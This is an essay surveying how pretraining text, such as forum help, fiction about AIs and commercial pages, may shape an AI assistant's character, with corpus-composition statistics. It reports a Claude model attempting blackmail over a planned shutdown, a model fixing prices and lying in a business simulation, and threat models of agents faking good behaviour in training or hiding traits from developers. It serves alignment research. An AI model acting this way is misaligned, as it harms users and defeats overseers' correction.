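That is correct, and it defeats any version of the objection that concludes that helpers are insincere. It is a weaker answer to an objection about what models learn. A person can learn about volunteers by meeting some, but a pretrained model has only text. If helpful answers don't affect the model's estimate of their authors' motives, that estimate has to come from other text, such as novels, gossip, complaints about salespeople and marketers' advice to each other. Even if nine in ten volunteers were sincere, the model could underestimate that share.

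The optimist's stronger reply is that people have little reason to perform without an audience or anything to gain. In that situation, someone only performing care might write a good answer with probability 0.1 instead of 0.8. The likelihood ratio is then 9, and a single ten-minute answer raises the odds of sincerity from 2:1 to 18:1, further than the three evenings did. Many forum threads fit this description, such as those where someone carefully answers a six-year-old question.

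Web crawlers collect almost only public pages, so most of the help that people give without an audience, in private messages or in person, never enters the training data. People who help for show also have reason to post where the readers are, so help in popular threads is the weakest evidence of care. Even help in a quiet thread could be for show, since some people may need only one grateful stranger as an audience.

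Another reply is that a corpus holds far more than a single answer. If one thread in a thousand contains a revealing episode, ten million threads contain 10,000 of them, which should be plenty for a model to learn what such episodes look like. Learning from them how many helpers are sincere is harder. Suppose 20% of helpers who get the chance to make a demanding rescue do so. If the rate is 30% for sincere helpers and 5% for those who only act as if they care, then 60% of helpers are sincere. But the same 20% would appear if all helpers were alike and each took one chance in five.

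To distinguish these cases, a model would have to follow the same people through several episodes. If each person's episodes are independent given their motive, someone in the mixed population who has made one rescue that required sacrifice has a 27.5% chance of making the next. If all helpers are alike, the chance stays at 20%. A model could in principle learn this difference, but a person's posts are usually scattered over many pages, and the model would have to connect them by username or style.

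A motive that never shows in text may not matter. Marks and colleagues discuss the possibility that one persona is playing the Assistant as an actor plays a part. A faithful actor sets its own goals aside while in character, so it is no more dangerous than the character. An unfaithful actor changes the performance to serve its own goals. If a performed helper were always a faithful actor, it would be no more dangerous to users than a sincere one.

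By definition, though, a helper who only pretends to care will stop helping or change how he helps when his real aim requires it, so in some situations he must behave differently from a sincere helper. The danger is that the training text doesn't include those situations. Forum volunteers almost never had access to the email and bank accounts of the strangers they helped, whereas an AI agent may have both. A sincere helper and a pretender who write identical posts about boilers could use that access very differently, and learning to predict the posts would not have favoured either character.

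Developers can supply some of the missing evidence in post-training by choosing examples where the characters would act differently. Marks and colleagues consider how to train an assistant to keep its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation, confidential. The assistant could pretend not to know the instructions or say that it can't share them. Both replies keep the secret, but the first is a lie, and rewarding it would favour a character willing to lie. Rewarding the honest refusal is better evidence for an honest character, but it doesn't rule out a character that is honest because honesty scores well.

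## The case that the Assistant's character comes from elsewhere

Optimists about the helper genres and those who reply that helping online takes too little effort to show care both assume that volunteers' motives affect how an Assistant turns out. A third group doubts this and thinks something else determines the Assistant's character, whether the people answering questions online are mostly kind or mostly salesmen. Its members disagree about what that something is and whether it is good news.

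### Human writing as a whole

In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, compared AI training with evolution. Natural selection favoured animals that left more descendants, but the animals had no concept of reproductive fitness, so they could not come to want it. A language model already has human concepts such as goodness when post-training begins, so post-training can use them to shape what the Assistant wants.

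Garriga-Alonso used a similar idea in the debate with Hubinger. Some developers now give a model written principles and have it judge replies by them, with little human feedback. Garriga-Alonso thinks this works only because pretraining has already given the model a large and well-specified concept of good.

People write about kindness in nearly everything they write. A model could learn what it is from a novel, an obituary, or a family quarrel over who should look after an ageing parent. Most of this material would remain if a developer deleted every forum, wiki and tutorial from the corpus. Fiction even has an advantage over forum threads, because a narrator can tell readers why a man fixed the boiler. The objection that help takes little effort therefore barely weakens this kind of optimism.

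The weak point in this argument is that a model that understands kindness also understands spite, so something has to determine which one the Assistant shows. Post-training might do this directly by rewarding kind replies. But when kind and unkind characters would write the same reply, the model has to rely on what it knows about people who answer questions, and text by sincere helpers may still matter there. It would help determine which character the model adopts, while most of that character's values would come from other text.

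Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs will end up with alien motives. He read out a model's private reasoning about whether to cheat on a task, and the reasoning kept breaking into phrases like "they parted illusions". But he also thinks that people who became more worried when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, behaved strangely should have become less worried when later chatbots didn't. He doubts that safety requires an AI with exactly the right values. He would settle for one that follows instructions safely, perhaps refusing an abhorrent order but not resisting when people retrain it or shut it down. The safety of such an AI would depend less on whether it genuinely cares, though genuine care would still be welcome.

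### Stories about AIs

According to Marks and colleagues, one of the first things a model learns in post-training is that the Assistant is an AI. On their theory, the model will then draw on descriptions of AI behavior in its pretraining data, many of which come from fiction about machines that turn on people. They report that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world and make as many paperclips as possible, which a model would not learn from sincere helpers on a plumbing forum.

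Finished assistants seldom talk like the AIs in takeover stories. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso asks why models would suddenly start thinking about takeover when they hadn't so far, even though those stories were always in their training data. Post-training may well suppress the crudest archetypes, but these could still affect the Assistant's character in less obvious ways.

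Some evidence for this comes from inside the models. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) cites work by Templeton and colleagues in which asking Claude 3 Sonnet about itself activated features for robots, consciousness, moral agency and entrapment. A question about being an AI might make anyone think of robots, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Templeton and colleagues also found that features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa are commonly active in conversations with users, which is harder to explain this way.

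Marks and colleagues want developers to add stories about admirable AIs to the training text. They think this matters most for traits that few human characters have, such as being comfortable with having no lasting memory or with being switched off. Researchers have begun to test the approach. The rarity of these traits in human characters is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the helper genres. The man who explained the valve has never had to decide whether to let someone shut him down, so however kind he is, his posts give a model little evidence of what a kind AI would do.

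The Assistant does not always behave like an AI, though. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues take such slips as signs that the model is still drawing on human characters. It seems to draw on some kinds of human more than others. Guive Assadi, a researcher who has collected personal details that Claude invents, has never seen it claim to be a teenage mother or a long-haul truck driver.

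### An underspecified character

Fictional AIs may have been influential partly because early models had little other material on which to base the Assistant's character. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) argued in *the void* that developers had asked base models to play a character who did not yet exist. The corpus contained many fictional robots but no real AI that helped whoever wrote to it. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* summarizes the argument by saying that the character had a job but no life story. It could not remember earlier conversations, and nobody had settled what kind of thing it was.

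Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* (2026) traces the history of the Assistant character. In late 2021, Anthropic introduced the idea of a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant, mostly as a way to think about future AIs. OpenAI then hired 40 contractors to rank a model's replies and trained it towards the ones they preferred. ChatGPT's first system prompt began by describing the Assistant as a large language model trained by OpenAI, which left open whether it should sound robotic, sarcastic or like HAL 9000.

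One guess is that models inferred the Assistant's character from its tone. Developers wanted replies that were cheerful, friendly and truthful, and that would never embarrass the company. A model looking for the sort of person who writes like that would find a close match in customer service, and chatbots have often sounded that way. If this guess is right, it counts against the optimistic view that sincere helpers in web text make models likely to care. A help desk worker may well like the people she talks to, but her employer requires the friendliness, and she would sound much the same to a customer she couldn't stand. Models would have based the Assistant on workers like her, even though the corpus also contained sincere volunteers. But the only evidence for this is the Assistant's tone, and sincere people can have a professional manner too.

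Similar reasoning might explain why some of Google's Gemini models have expressed extreme distress over difficult coding tasks, as Marks and colleagues note. If developers reward a character for deferring to users and constantly checking its own work, they may end up with an anxious people-pleaser who helps mainly to be liked.

According to nostalgebraist, the gap gradually fills with text about AI assistants, which enters later training data and gives later models an idea of what they are like. In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, Janus, another pseudonymous writer, argued that traces of earlier models influence new ones more than any particular discussion of AI does. Janus warned that if base models tend to imitate Sydney when they act as chatbots, and developers simply penalise any mention of Sydney, a model may learn to hide the resemblance rather than lose it.

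The helper genres could still influence the Assistant's character indirectly. If the first version of ChatGPT took its manner partly from forum volunteers, and later assistants learned from ChatGPT, then those assistants have inherited something from the volunteers, along with whatever ChatGPT took from the help desk.

Developers now write much more of the character themselves. Anthropic has published a long constitution for Claude, which Marks and colleagues describe as partly an attempt to create a new archetype. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist nonetheless has the impression that personas are becoming less coherent even as models become more capable. Richard Ngo, who also commented on *the void*, doubts that the problem is unique to AI. A child, for example, may want to be polite before knowing what politeness involves,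 and work out the details later.

### Characters for more capable systems

Hubinger accepts that most current models are pretty well aligned, but in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) he worries that the range of likely characters will change as models improve. He imagines a model that could play any of four characters. Two are fictional AIs less capable than people, and two behave as the model guesses a real superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would. In each pair, only one means well. A weak model plays a superintelligence badly, so reinforcement learning favours the fictional AIs. As the model gets better at playing a superintelligence, acting like a fictional AI starts to limit its performance, and training favours the superintelligent characters instead.

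Hubinger thinks that much of the crude misbehaviour seen in tests comes from something like the fictional villain. In one test, a Claude model read a made-up company's emails and learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In some runs it tried to blackmail him. A character based on a guess about real superintelligence might hide its aims much better.

Some invented numbers show how ability can outweigh a prior. Suppose a model starts out 100 times as likely to play a forum volunteer as a superintelligence. On a very hard task, the volunteer succeeds once in a million attempts and the superintelligence once in a hundred. By Bayes' rule, one success changes the odds from 100:1 in favour of the volunteer to 100:1 against. The odds turn against him because he is less able, however sincere he is. If the model can combine his good will with much greater ability,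 success favours that character just as much as an equally able villain, so the calculation does not show that the volunteer's replacement is unkind.

Garriga-Alonso replied that a model's guess about a misaligned superintelligence would probably be incoherent, and would only sound clever, because no real superintelligence has written anything for the model to learn from. Hubinger agreed that it would take a lot of optimisation to make a model literally predict one, and said that the real shift would be more gradual than in his example. The over-the-top misbehaviour of current models still troubled him, because it suggested to him that developers had not yet selected very hard for ability.

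Web text has no superintelligent writers, which is also a problem for optimists. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) accepts that the persona selection model is roughly true but argues that it will fail for superintelligent systems. The essay compares a base model to a market in which traders bet on the next token and good predictors grow rich. Training the model to be helpful only moves money between traders who are already rich, so a few examples can have a large effect. A superintelligence would need traders that the market has never had, and nothing guarantees that they would favour the same values.

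In one of the essay's examples, a robot controlled by Claude is trying to make coffee, and a baby is in the way. A friendly character won't think of kicking the baby aside, or will reject the idea after considering the result. The essay uses made-up verbs for choices that only a superintelligence would face, because a character from 2026 would have no concepts for those choices. Humans who became superintelligent would also have to extend their values to such choices. According to the essay, they would do it by learning and reflecting, whereas a model would get there through vast amounts of reward for solving maths and programming problems. This difference would count against a prior drawn from novels and moral philosophy as much as one drawn from forums.

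One reader answered that humans who enhanced themselves would have no kind superintelligence to copy either. Another expected the motives that post-training had strengthened to persist as a model improved. On that view, the danger is a character who had only been signalling virtue and stops once it gains power. It would then matter a great deal whether the Assistant began as a sincere helper or was only acting like one, so the helper genres could matter even for superhuman systems.

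### What heavy reinforcement learning rewards

Hubinger worries most about reinforcement learning on long tasks that involve influencing the world, such as running a company. In early 2024 he estimated a 20–25% chance that this would be catastrophic. He estimated a 10–15% chance that developers would accidentally select a bad persona with catastrophic results, and a 5–10% chance of catastrophic misalignment from pretraining alone. He has since lowered the pretraining estimate to 1–5%.

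Money and influence help a company succeed, so training a model to improve a company's results rewards it for seeking them. Hubinger thinks that a little reinforcement learning brings out a persona the base model already has, but that enough on long tasks would probably create an agent with long-term goals. Most such agents would want to behave well during training to keep their goals. When he wrote in late 2025, developers had done little training of this kind.

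One simulation hints at what such training might reward. According to Marks and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to run a business for maximum profit, and it colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. Forum volunteers seldom have such incentives, but many merchants do, so the model may have been playing a ruthless businessman from its training text rather than acting on a new motive.

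The evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning can create something that was not in the base model. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with no pretraining have learned superhuman chess through reinforcement learning, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a human character. They also cite one study in which small language models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch, and another in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes. They still expect training to reuse personas where it can, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes.

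A forum user called jan thinks that *the void* underestimates post-training, because large amounts of reinforcement learning create new circuitry. In reply, nostalgebraist pointed to models that researchers had trained to write insecure code. Their whole character seemed to change, which would be odd if training had only added a new habit. But that training was narrow fine-tuning, while jan's claim is about reinforcement learning on a much larger scale.

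Garriga-Alonso's main answer to Hubinger is that developers will probably never select hard enough to overcome the benign prior, partly because they can also look for bad motives by using other models to monitor a model's reasoning and probes to read its internal state. Hubinger replied that developers will apply huge pressure towards objectives that directly reward seeking power. Good characters in the prior don't help unless they would also do whatever earns the reward.

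In an earlier comment on *the void*, Hubinger had put this in terms of bits. He guessed that more discussion of AI risk in the corpus might shift the odds between a good and a bad persona by a couple of bits, while post-training applies many orders of magnitude more optimisation. Two bits multiply the odds by 4, and twenty by about a million. Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, suspected that real training is far from Bayesian and thought Hubinger's point would at best halve the worry about what the corpus contains.

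The prior should be compared only with the part of optimisation that distinguishes between characters, because the rest can't change their odds. Rewarding boiler advice that a sincere and a performed helper would both give favours neither. But a shopkeeper who cares about her customers won't fix prices, so she earns less, and training on profit alone selects against her. If each round of training halved her odds against a ruthless rival, twenty rounds would cut them by a factor of about a million, and the number of kind people who wrote the corpus would hardly matter.

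## How much of crawled text these genres make up

When rewards favor neither a sincere helper nor one who is only acting, the amount of helpful text in the corpus could still matter a good deal. Researchers can't count sincere helpers directly, since they don't know the helpers' motives, but they can count the kinds of pages where people help each other.

### Sorting 200 billion tokens by format

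The count that best fits the helper genres comes from Wettig and colleagues, who started with about 1.6 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text. They used simple rules to remove noisy pages and then removed duplicates, which left 200 billion tokens. They labelled every page with one of 24 formats and, separately, one of 24 topics, such as health or games.

Labelling every page with a large model would have been extremely expensive, so they trained a small model to imitate a large one, a method called distillation. They gave Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which has 405 billion parameters, the address and text of a page and a description of each format, and it assigned each format a probability. They shuffled the formats for each new page because the order of options can affect a model's answer. They then trained a classifier nearly 3,000 times smaller, first on a million pages labelled by a cheaper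 Llama model and then on 80,000 labelled by the large one, and used it to label the whole corpus.

On test pages, the classifier chose the same format as the large model, Llama, 91.8% of the time on average, and 80.5% of the time for the worst format. Both figures cover only the 79% of pages on which Llama was at least 75% confident, so the classifier probably does worse on the rest. They also measure agreement with Llama, which can be wrong. Even on the confident pages, Llama gave the same format only 97% of the time when the researchers reshuffled the options and examples.

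Four of the formats come close to the helper genres. Question-and-answer forums such as Stack Exchange make up 0.8% of the tokens, tutorials 3.6%, and knowledge articles, which include Wikipedia, another 3.6%. Comment sections and discussion forums, which Wettig and colleagues merged because models had trouble telling them apart, make up 8.3%. The thread about the boiler would probably fall in this merged category, since an ordinary forum has no explicit question-and-answer layout. Together the four formats make up 16.3% of the corpus, or about one token in six.

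Personal blogs alone make up 22.9% of the cleaned crawl. Pages that mostly sell or promote something, or support a company's customers, make up 19.6%: product pages (11.5%), organisations' news (3.4%), spam and advertisements (2.2%), organisations' "about" pages (1.7%) and customer support (0.8%). So the crawl contains somewhat more commercial and organisational text than text in the four helper formats. It also contains as much customer support as question-and-answer forum text, and the writer of a company's troubleshooting guide may explain a fix as patiently as a volunteer would.

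The smallest shares are the least certain. If the classifier wrongly labelled one in every 200 other pages as a question-and-answer forum, and those pages were of average length, the mistakes would account for about 0.5 of that format's 0.8 percentage points. The total for all four formats is less sensitive to labelling errors, because confusing a question-and-answer forum with a discussion forum doesn't change it.

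The total could also undercount help, because each page gets only one format. A blog post explaining how the writer restrung her guitar, for example, probably counts as a personal blog. If a tenth of all blog text were like this, it would add 2.3 percentage points to the total, nearly three times the share of question-and-answer forums.

### A second count, by register

Linguists sort web pages by register, the variety of language used in a particular situation, such as a news report or a forum discussion. In *Exploring the composition of the searchable web*, Biber, Egbert and Davies noted that surprisingly little was known about how common each register was online. Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024) later developed a classifier using annotated web pages in 16 languages. The classifier is a useful check on the first count because its labels don't come from Llama.

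Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, used the classifier's labels for the English part of HPLT 2.0, a corpus drawn from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. They chose a version that had been deduplicated but not cleaned further, since cleaning might remove more of some registers than others. The nine main registers in this version contain about 2,849 billion tokens. How-to pages and instructions make up 100 billion of these (3.5%), and interactive discussion makes up 314 billion (11.0%).

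These figures are close to those of Wettig and colleagues, who found 3.6% for tutorials and 9.1% for the two kinds of forum together. The match for tutorials is partly luck, because Myntti and colleagues list another 70 billion tokens on pages that are both instructions and informational descriptions, and including them would raise the how-to share to about 5.8%. The 2,849 billion tokens also include 306 billion of machine translation, for which Wettig and colleagues have no category. Still, two teams using different corpora and classifiers found that instructions make up a few percent of English web text and discussion roughly a tenth.

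The two counts can't be used to check each other's figures for wikis, because the second count's register for wikis also covers information sites in general. That register accounts for 24% of the tokens, compared with 3.6% for knowledge articles in the first count. Advertising and commercial pages make up about 15% in the second count, a little less than the commercial and organisational total in the first.

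The balance between helping and selling also depends on the language, so a model trained on many languages is trained on a different mix of writers in each. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) counted pages rather than tokens in a newer version of the corpus. Between 31% and 37% of pages in Czech, Polish, Slovak, Danish, French, Dutch and German were informational persuasion, often descriptions meant to sell something. In a random sample of English pages, descriptions of a thing or person were the most common type, at 33%. In Esperanto, half the pages were encyclopedia articles.

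Deduplication changes the mix too. Blogs and encyclopedia articles were the most frequent subtypes in HPLT 2.0, but news reports and sales descriptions overtook them in the new version. Oepen and colleagues think this is probably because they removed duplicates across all the crawls at once for most languages, though not for English. Crawlers collect the same Wikipedia pages repeatedly, so a corpus that keeps the copies gives more weight to Wikipedia's writers.

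### Estimating support-group text

Neither count has a category for support groups, but the topic labels allow a rough estimate. Health accounts for 6.5% of the tokens in Wettig and colleagues' corpus, and social life, which covers family, friends and relationships, for 4.8%. If comment sections and discussion forums were as common within these topics as everywhere else, the overlap would be

(6.5% + 4.8%) × 8.3% ≈ 0.9%

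This assumes that topic and format are independent, which is roughly true for the corpus as a whole. Wettig and colleagues found that the normalized mutual information between topic and format was about 0.10, on a scale where 0 means a page's topic gives no information about its format and 1 means each fully determines the other. They also relied on independence when they multiplied their best topic mixture by their best format mixture to choose training data. Models trained on the combination scored better on average than models trained with either mixture alone.

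A low average doesn't guarantee that independence holds for a particular pair, such as health and comment sections. For single pairs, Wettig and colleagues used the score

log[p(T, F) / (p(T) × p(F))] / log[1 / p(T, F)]

where p(T, F) is the share of text with both topic T and format F. Independence gives a score of 0. Most pairs are close to 0, but for pairs this rare, even a small score matters. If social life and comment sections scored 0.1, their overlap would be 0.66% of the corpus instead of the 0.40% that independence predicts. If health also scored 0.1 with comment sections, the whole estimate would rise to 1.5%. If both scored −0.1, it would fall to 0.5%.

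The estimate also includes a lot of text unrelated to support groups, since comment sections about health include arguments about diets under news articles and recommendations for vitamin brands. It may also miss people who comfort each other after losing their jobs, if their posts are classified under education and jobs, and people who share their worries about debt, if theirs are classified under finance. Mentoring threads are even harder to estimate because the retired machinist's advice would fall under whatever topic he was teaching.

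0.9% is a reasonable figure for public discussion of health and personal life, but support groups are probably a minority of it. Groups that require members to log in contribute almost nothing to crawled text.

### What quality filters keep

Developers rarely train on the cleaned crawl as it stands. They often use a quality filter to keep only the highest-scoring pages, which can change the balance of formats considerably. Wettig and colleagues examined two such filters, each of which kept about 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens.

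The FineWeb-Edu classifier, trained on ratings by a large Llama model, scores each page for educational value. The DCLM filter is a simpler classifier that scores pages by how closely their words and word pairs resemble those in a reference collection. The table gives each format's percentage of tokens before and after filtering.

| Format | Cleaned crawl | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
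| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Tutorials | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| **Four helper formats** | **16.3** | **27.5** | **27.0** |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Other commercial and organisational pages | 8.1 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |

Both filters raise the helper formats to more than a quarter of the text, but in very different ways. FineWeb-Edu increases the share of knowledge articles about fourfold. These articles usually have a neutral style, so they reveal less about their authors than a conversation does. The other three formats barely change in total, from 12.7% to 12.3%, but the share of comment sections falls by roughly half, and forums and comment sections together fall to about 60% of their original share.

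The DCLM filter raises the share of all four formats. It multiplies the share of question-and-answer forums by 3.2, more than any other format, and that of comment sections by 1.5. The filter's reference collection helps explain these increases. Wettig and colleagues describe it as mostly conversations with GPT-4. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) reports that it combines OpenHermes 2.5, a dataset of machine-written examples for training assistants, with posts from Reddit's ExplainLikeImFive, where volunteers answer requests for simple explanations.

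Pages that score as similar to an assistant's dialogue are unusually likely to come from question-and-answer forums, which is some evidence for the resemblance version of the optimistic argument. However, the result is partly circular, because the filter was trained on volunteers' explanations. The filter also looks only at words and word pairs, so it can detect an explanatory style but hardly why someone is explaining.

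The filter also roughly halves the share of customer support pages. This slightly weakens the guess that an assistant most resembles a help desk, but most of these pages are troubleshooting guides rather than conversations with staff.

The filters have an even larger effect on commercial and organisational pages, which fall from 19.6% of the text to 9.2% under FineWeb-Edu and 5.4% under the DCLM filter. Before filtering, the helper formats contain less text than these pages. Afterwards they contain three times as much under FineWeb-Edu and five times as much under the DCLM filter.

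Filtering for explanatory writing is only partly good news for an optimist. It will remove a page that just says "Buy now", but not a skilful salesman's advice about a valve, so the insincere help that remains in the corpus is likely to be the kind that looks most like sincere help.

Filters also choose between pages of the same format, which these percentages don't measure. To test how much this matters, Wettig and colleagues trained models on pages chosen at random, but with the same mix of topics and formats that each filter had produced. This reproduced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average improvement on nine tests, but only 35% of the DCLM filter's. Much of the DCLM filter's effect must therefore come from which blogs or comment threads it keeps. Those threads may well contain more explanation and less quarrelling than the average thread, but Wettig and colleagues didn't check this.

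### Choosing text for test scores

Developers can also set the proportions directly. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on random mixtures of formats and used the results to predict the best mixture for two common tests, one of knowledge and one of common sense. In the predicted mixture, tutorials rose from 3.6% to 20.3%. The four helper formats together made up 35.5%, even though comment sections fell to 6.2%. Models trained on this mixture averaged 53.4% across the nine tests, versus 51.6% with the original proportions.

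Myntti and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a separate model on each register. The model trained on how-to pages was among the best, and the one trained on interactive discussion was among the weaker ones. Adding discussion to a mixture of the strongest registers made the results worse. A developer who cares only about test scores has a reason to add instructions and remove conversation. The DCLM filter is a partial exception, since it improves test scores while keeping more comment sections.

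The FineWeb-Edu filter is especially likely to remove text from support groups, since it cuts social life from 4.8% of the text to 1.3%. If topic and format remain independent after filtering, discussion of personal relationships would fall from about 0.40% of the corpus to 0.06%, while discussion of health would rise slightly, from 0.54% to 0.63%. The DCLM filter would instead raise the combined estimate for the two from 0.9% to about 1.5%.

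Hojel and colleagues labelled 23.6 billion web pages, using labels that include Wettig and colleagues' formats, so that developers can select the pages they want with a simple query. Their recipe for medical text includes academic writing and knowledge articles but excludes comment sections, personal blogs and anything labelled as a social or forum page. Their recipes for mathematics and programming include forums. A developer who followed these recipes would keep a stranger's explanation of a spreadsheet formula, but the medical selection would leave out a woman's message telling a man that her nights got easier in the second month. Her message is of little use for teaching facts and reasoning, which is the recipes' purpose, but it shows a model more about what caring about someone looks like than the spreadsheet explanation does.

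### From pages to people

A page's format is weak evidence of its author's motive. For example, a hardware shop's general guide to hanging a door could count as a tutorial, but its author may want readers to succeed, to buy hinges, or both. Knowledge articles include work by paid encyclopedia writers and by Wikipedia volunteers. The 16.3% therefore covers text that might help a reader, regardless of who wrote it or why.

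Comment sections are the biggest uncertainty because they account for half of the total and many consist of quarrels, jokes or people agreeing with each other about politics. If only a quarter of comment text comes from exchanges in which someone tries to help, helpful text in the four formats would make up about 10.1% of crawled text rather than 16.3%. The figure would fall to about 2.9% if we also left out tutorials and knowledge articles and counted only exchanges in which one person visibly answers another.

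Token counts also don't show how many people wrote the text. A forum member who writes 10,000 long answers contributes as much text as thousands of people who each answer once. A token count therefore can't distinguish a web with many helpful people from one with a few prolific ones, although the two would be very different evidence about how people normally behave. Wikis have the opposite problem, because dozens of editors may have written an article that reads as if it had one author.

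People asking for help write much of this text. The woman with the boiler might describe her problem in three paragraphs and get the reply "Tighten the nut under the valve." In a support group, most of the words may describe the members' own troubles. If askers wrote half of the 2.9%, the helpers' own words would make up about 1.4% of the corpus. In a corpus with these proportions and Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens, that would still be about 85 billion tokens, nearly twice as many as Olmo 3's developers used for post-training.

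## Selected sources, machine-written text and the decline of volunteer forums

Developers add hand-picked sources to crawled web text and have other models rewrite many of the pages, so counting the formats in a crawl only partly shows what a model is trained on. The web is also changing, as people ask chatbots questions they used to post on forums.

### Named sources in open training mixes

Early open corpora included volunteers' sites as separate sources. In the Pile, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, Stack Exchange, the family of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, had a weight of about 5.1%, and English Wikipedia had about 1.5%. Another 10% came from web pages linked in well-rated Reddit posts, so Reddit users helped choose that text but mostly didn't write it. For Meta's first LLaMA model (2023), 2% of the training data came from Stack Exchange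 and 4.5% from Wikipedia in 20 languages.

These sources have almost disappeared as separate items in Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues took 76.1% of their pretraining mix from Common Crawl, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.9% from code on GitHub. Most of the rest is mathematics. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04%, and neither Stack Exchange nor Reddit is listed. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists seven sources for the main pretraining mix of the previous model, OLMo 2, and Stack Exchange and Reddit aren't among them either. Researchers still use the Olmo 3 mix. The experimental models in *SwaFlow* (November 2026) train on it, with Wikipedia at the same 0.04%.

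The small size of these sources explains much of the change. Ettinger and colleagues had only 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks, so even seven copies would have made up about 0.4% of a 5.9-trillion-token mix. They left small sources out of pretraining unless there was enough text to affect the model, and kept the valuable ones for midtraining. The crawl can also pick up volunteers' text from wikis and public forums, so 0.04% understates what the model learned from people like the editor who corrected the railway bridge.

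For midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues returned to Reddit, picked out forums on academic subjects and had GPT-4o mini rewrite posts and their comments as multiple-choice questions. These questions make up 5.9% of the 100-billion-token midtraining mix, more than twice as many tokens as Wikipedia contributed to pretraining. In a small trial, adding them raised scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by three points. But the rewriting reduces a patient explanation of why the sky is blue, and the answer to a follow-up question, to four options and a correct letter. Sources that Ettinger and colleagues label as synthetic make up more than half of the midtraining mix.

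### What other developers disclose

Few developers publish this much detail. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), the makers of proprietary models usually give a cutoff date, the size of the corpus or the main sources, but keep the detailed composition private. Developers of downloadable models often disclose little more. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases against 24 criteria for pretraining disclosure. Only three of the 14 fully open releases met the criterion for saying which kinds of text the corpus contained, and none of the 27 that offered the weights without most of the data and code did. Disclosure can also get worse over time. Meta named the sources and proportions for its first LLaMA, but its later reports have no equivalent breakdown.

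NVIDIA is more open about its training data than most developers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. Filtered and machine-rewritten web pages account for about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion. The training data includes Reddit, but NVIDIA groups it with two other collections in a category called Crawl++, so Reddit's own share is unclear.

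Anyone who makes claims about the helpers in Claude's or ChatGPT's training data is therefore extrapolating from other companies' models. This is reasonable for crawled text, because developers crawl much the same web. The case is much weaker for selected sources, because one developer could include ten times as much Stack Exchange text as another without outsiders knowing.

### Pages that models rewrite

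Developers of large models have begun to run short of good web text, and repeating the same pages helps less each time. One solution is to have a model reword existing pages. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) did this on a very large scale in *Nemotron-CC*. They scored crawled pages with three quality classifiers, then used Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, to rewrite the best and worst pages in short segments. It rewrote the worst pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove noise and errors. It rewrote the best ones in five ways, including a Wikipedia-style version, a list of facts and a set of questions with answers. One question is whether flossing matters for someone who already brushes twice a day, and the answer explains that floss reaches places a brush can't.

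The finished dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which models wrote about 1.9 trillion. Su and colleagues count 499.5 billion tokens for the question-and-answer version, or 8% of the total, but this may include original text because they attached the questions to the end of the segments they were about. Since the original pages came to 451.3 billion tokens, the questions and answers must account for at least 48 billion. If question-and-answer forums made up 0.8% of the 4.4 trillion tokens of human text, the same share Wettig and colleagues found in their crawl, they would supply about 35 billion. Even on the lowest estimate, the machine-written questions and answers would contain more text than the volunteer forums.

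NVIDIA has since extended the method in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which reports another 2.1 trillion tokens from rewriting pages of slightly lower quality. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues showed in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (April 2026) that a much smaller model can do the rewriting. They used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to turn web pages into 486 billion tokens of tutorials, lists of frequently asked questions, tables and mathematics problems. The tutorial prompt requires clear, numbered steps, and the question-list prompt requires an order from basic to advanced. A classifier of web formats would presumably label much of the result as tutorials, so the share of tutorials in a corpus can rise without anyone having set out to teach.

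These datasets make it hard to say whose motive is behind a helpful page. Suppose the man with the shop link writes a page about boiler pressure and a model turns it into questions and answers. He wanted to sell boilers, the model was carrying out an instruction, and the developer who wrote the instruction wanted better test scores. None of them was thinking of the woman whose boiler keeps losing pressure, but the result might be exactly what she needs.

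Rewriting also removes evidence about why the original author wrote. In one prompt, Su and colleagues ask the model for the knowledge in a passage and tell it to disregard uninformative content. This would probably remove both the salesman's link and a sincere helper's offer to look at a photograph of the valve. Both men would have written the text that remains, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

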